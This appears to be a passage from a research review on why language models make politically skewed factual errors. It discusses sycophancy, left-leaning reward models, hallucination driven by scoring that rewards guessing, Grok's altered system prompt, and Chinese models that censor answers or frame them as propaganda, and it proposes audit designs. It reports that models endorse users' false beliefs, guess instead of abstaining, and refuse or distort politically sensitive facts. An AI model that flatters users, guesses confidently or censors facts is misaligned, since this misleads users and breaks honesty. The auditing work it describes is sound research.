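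Real raters seem to reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The paper also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

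Users also reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When people described conflicts in which an online community had judged them in the wrong, the models took their side 51% of the time. In experiments, 2,405 participants trusted sycophantic answers more and were more inclined to use the model again. The study covers approval of people's conduct rather than agreement with false claims.

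*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) provides more direct evidence about falsehoods. The researchers trained five models to give warmer answers and compared each with its original version. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the warm models more often endorsed users' false beliefs, especially when the users sounded sad. Differences in pretraining can't explain this, because each warm model started from the model it was compared with. The experiment shows that training for warmth can cause such errors, though not that it caused them in any company's chatbot.

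Sycophantic errors follow the user, so they can favour the left in one conversation and the right in the next. To measure this, an evaluator can put the same mirrored pairs to a model as a left-wing user and as a right-wing user. Suppose the average signed error is +0.30 for the left-wing user and −0.10 for the right-wing one. Then

fixed lean = (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = +0.10

pull toward the user = (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20.

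When the model knows nothing about the user, the pull should disappear, along with the errors it causes. An audit that uses only such blank users can therefore miss sycophancy entirely, and one that asks each question only once may understate it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

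A model may make assumptions about the user even when the prompt doesn't describe one. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. That range rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. When the researchers asked what an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

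Some of the apparent fixed left lean may therefore be sycophancy toward an imagined left-leaning user. Alternatively, the models may have simply repeated their own answers when asked what the user wanted to hear. The survey covered opinions, so repeating the experiment with false claims would show whether factual errors shift as much.

### Reward models that lean left

Rewards could also produce a lean that is the same for every user. The 2024 study *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* found that reward models trained for truthfulness usually leaned left. The team trained Pythia base models of three sizes, each on four sets of true and false statements. The larger models usually leaned further left.

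The researchers removed the political content they had found, then tested whether wording could explain the lean, as it might if false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often. A simple model that used only short word sequences showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets. The reward models also preferred right-leaning statements on taxes, so they hadn't learned that the left is correct on every issue. The study did not establish what caused the lean.

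Later research makes pretraining a more likely source of the lean. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different base models while controlling for the source and amount of training data. The reward models' values still differed depending on the base model. The Pythia models were trained on The Pile, a collection in which left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about 2.6 to 1, so the 2024 lean may have come from that data. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models also leaned further left on a German voting quiz, but that result doesn't show which training stage caused this.

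These studies scored political opinions, so they don't show that reward models cause skewed falsehoods. If a reward model favours left-leaning claims whether or not they are true, the assistant should learn a lower threshold for accepting them. An audit would then find that c differs between left-leaning and right-leaning claims, but d′ differs little.

### Rewards for guessing

Scoring that rewards guesses can explain why a model makes many errors, but not why those errors favour one side. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) divide plausible statements into valid ones and errors. They show mathematically that a base model's error rate should be at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify such statements. Their argument treats all errors alike, so it doesn't predict which side they will favour.

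On a factual quiz called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the penalty for each error. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

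Rewards for guessing can still make an existing lean more harmful. Suppose a model makes 200 wrong guesses, of which 120 favour the left and 80 favour the right. If a stated penalty for wrong answers eliminates three-quarters of the guesses on each side, 30 that favour the left and 20 that favour the right remain. The split is still 60:40, but the surplus of falsehoods favouring the left falls from 40 to 10.

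An evaluator can use such penalties to investigate the cause of a skew. If the model makes fewer errors but the split stays the same, the lean doesn't depend on guessing. If the split becomes more even, the lean was strongest where the model was least sure, as the *Directional Hallucinations* study suggested for two of its four models.

### Instructions and censorship

A developer can also skew answers deliberately, through post-training, a filter or the system prompt. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The pattern fits that explanation, because the behaviour concerned one topic and started suddenly. A skew from pretraining would not appear overnight in a model already in use.

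Grok's overall slant is much weaker evidence of deliberate instruction. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), *PoliticsBench* gave Grok an average of −7.8, while the other seven models averaged between 19 and 39. Grok's scores varied so much across the 20 scenarios that chance could easily explain why its average differed from zero (p = 0.27). Even a clear lean to the right would not show whether it came from instructions, ratings or text.

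Chinese models provide evidence of topic-specific control. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers checked four models' Chinese-language answers to 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The reviewers found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. About 11 of DeepSeek's 32 answers (34%) also contained factual errors. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 questions accurately and in detail in English, but in Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

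GLM-Z1 gave the facts in English, so ignorance can't explain its refusals. Deliberate censorship is the most natural explanation, though the evidence doesn't show who decided on it or at what stage. The propaganda framing is harder to interpret because state censorship also shapes Chinese-language text, so a model could learn official accounts in pretraining without any special instruction.

Refusals alone aren't proof of censorship either. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that its method sometimes counted a reply as a refusal when the model said it didn't know the political figure. Some models also refuse more requests of every kind. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a way to allow for this, using 58 pairs of political and non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The quantity of interest is

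(Chinese models' political refusal rate − their non-political rate) − (US models' political refusal rate − their non-political rate).

Suppose Chinese models refuse 60% of political requests and 40% of the others, while US models refuse 30% and 25%. The gap is 20 percentage points for the Chinese models and 5 for the US models, and a general tendency to refuse can't explain the 15-point difference. The design has four models from each country, and there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

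### Comparing base models with assistants

Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can isolate the effect of post-training, because the two have the same size, architecture and pretraining text. Models from different companies differ in these as well as in post-training. In OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 pairs of base models and assistants, asking each model separately for the probabilities of success and failure.

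| Model | Base model's score | Assistant's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
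| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training shifted the models' probability estimates toward what the benchmark calls pessimism in all five Qwen pairs, and toward what it calls optimism in all four Llama pairs. This is good evidence against any general claim that post-training makes models more optimistic or more pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the Qwen recipe gave more weight to truthfulness and the Llama recipe to helpfulness, but they present this as an untested hypothesis.

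The data do not fully support the names "optimism" and "pessimism", because a consistent lean toward success cancels out of the score. The Llama assistants may have become more likely to give any outcome a high probability. The study also says that post-training "sets the sign of the bias", but the score changed sign in only six of the 11 pairs. One of those six, Qwen3-14B, ended at −0.1, which is practically zero.

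Another limit is that the researchers' software could read only 58–63% of the answers from the two Llama-3.1 base models and 11% of those from the Mistral base model. If 40% of the Llama answers were missing, those answers would have needed to average about +52 for the 8B model and +35 for the 70B model to cancel the shifts, which seems unlikely. For Mistral, an average of just +4.9 in the missing answers would be enough, so its result is very weak evidence. At least 91% of answers were readable for the other base models, including all five from Qwen.

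The 11 pairs are also not independent experiments. If the five Qwen pairs were independent and each was equally likely to shift either way, all five would shift downward once in 32 times. But models in one family often share post-training data and methods, so the Qwen results may reflect one recipe that the company reused.

*Hidden Persuaders* made a similar comparison for political slant, asking three base models and their assistants to vote 100 times in a simulated contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

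| Model | Base model's votes for Biden | Assistant's votes for Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 85 | 100 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 47 | 100 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 100 | 100 |

The assistants also described Biden's policies more favourably than Trump's by a wider margin than the base models did. On neutral questions, for example, the average sentiment gap was 0.184 for the assistants and 0.127 for the base models. Post-training seems to have strengthened a lean that already existed, which fits the OLMo 3 finding that the base model and later versions leaned the same way.

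The voting results are hard to interpret on their own. Llama's base model voted for Trump only when his name came first, so the order of the names influenced at least some of its votes. Mixtral's nearly even split could reflect balanced preferences or random choices. Qwen's base model reached the maximum of 100, so the test could not detect a stronger lean in its assistant.

OptimismBench and *Hidden Persuaders* both show that post-training can change how a model answers, but neither scored false statements. To link post-training to a skew in falsehoods, an evaluator would have to ask both base models and the assistants trained from them the same mirrored factual questions.

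### What different error patterns suggest

The table assumes that the skew is real and that the audit used mirrored pairs.

| Pattern of errors | Cause it favours | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Errors switch sides with the user's stated view | Sycophancy | A fixed lean as the only cause |
| The skew is similar for left-wing, right-wing and blank users | A lean from text, ratings or instructions | Sycophancy |
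| Errors credit the more famous side with good outcomes and blame it for bad ones | Popularity shortcut | Political lean |
| Errors are frequent on rarely mentioned facts and divide evenly | Rewards for guessing | Directional bias |
| A stated penalty reduces the number of errors but not the skew | A lean that does not depend on guessing | Guessing as the cause of the skew |
| The base model already has the same skew | Pretraining text | Post-training as the only cause |
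| The skew first appears between two checkpoints | The data or rewards used between them | Pretraining text as the only cause |
| The skew disappears without web search | Search results | Training as the only cause |
| The skew disappears without the system prompt | Company instructions | Training as the only cause |
| The model states facts in one language but denies or refuses them in another | Censorship, or different text in each language | Ignorance of the facts |
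| Different companies' models give the same wrong answers | Similar training data, or tempting wrong options | A decision by one company |
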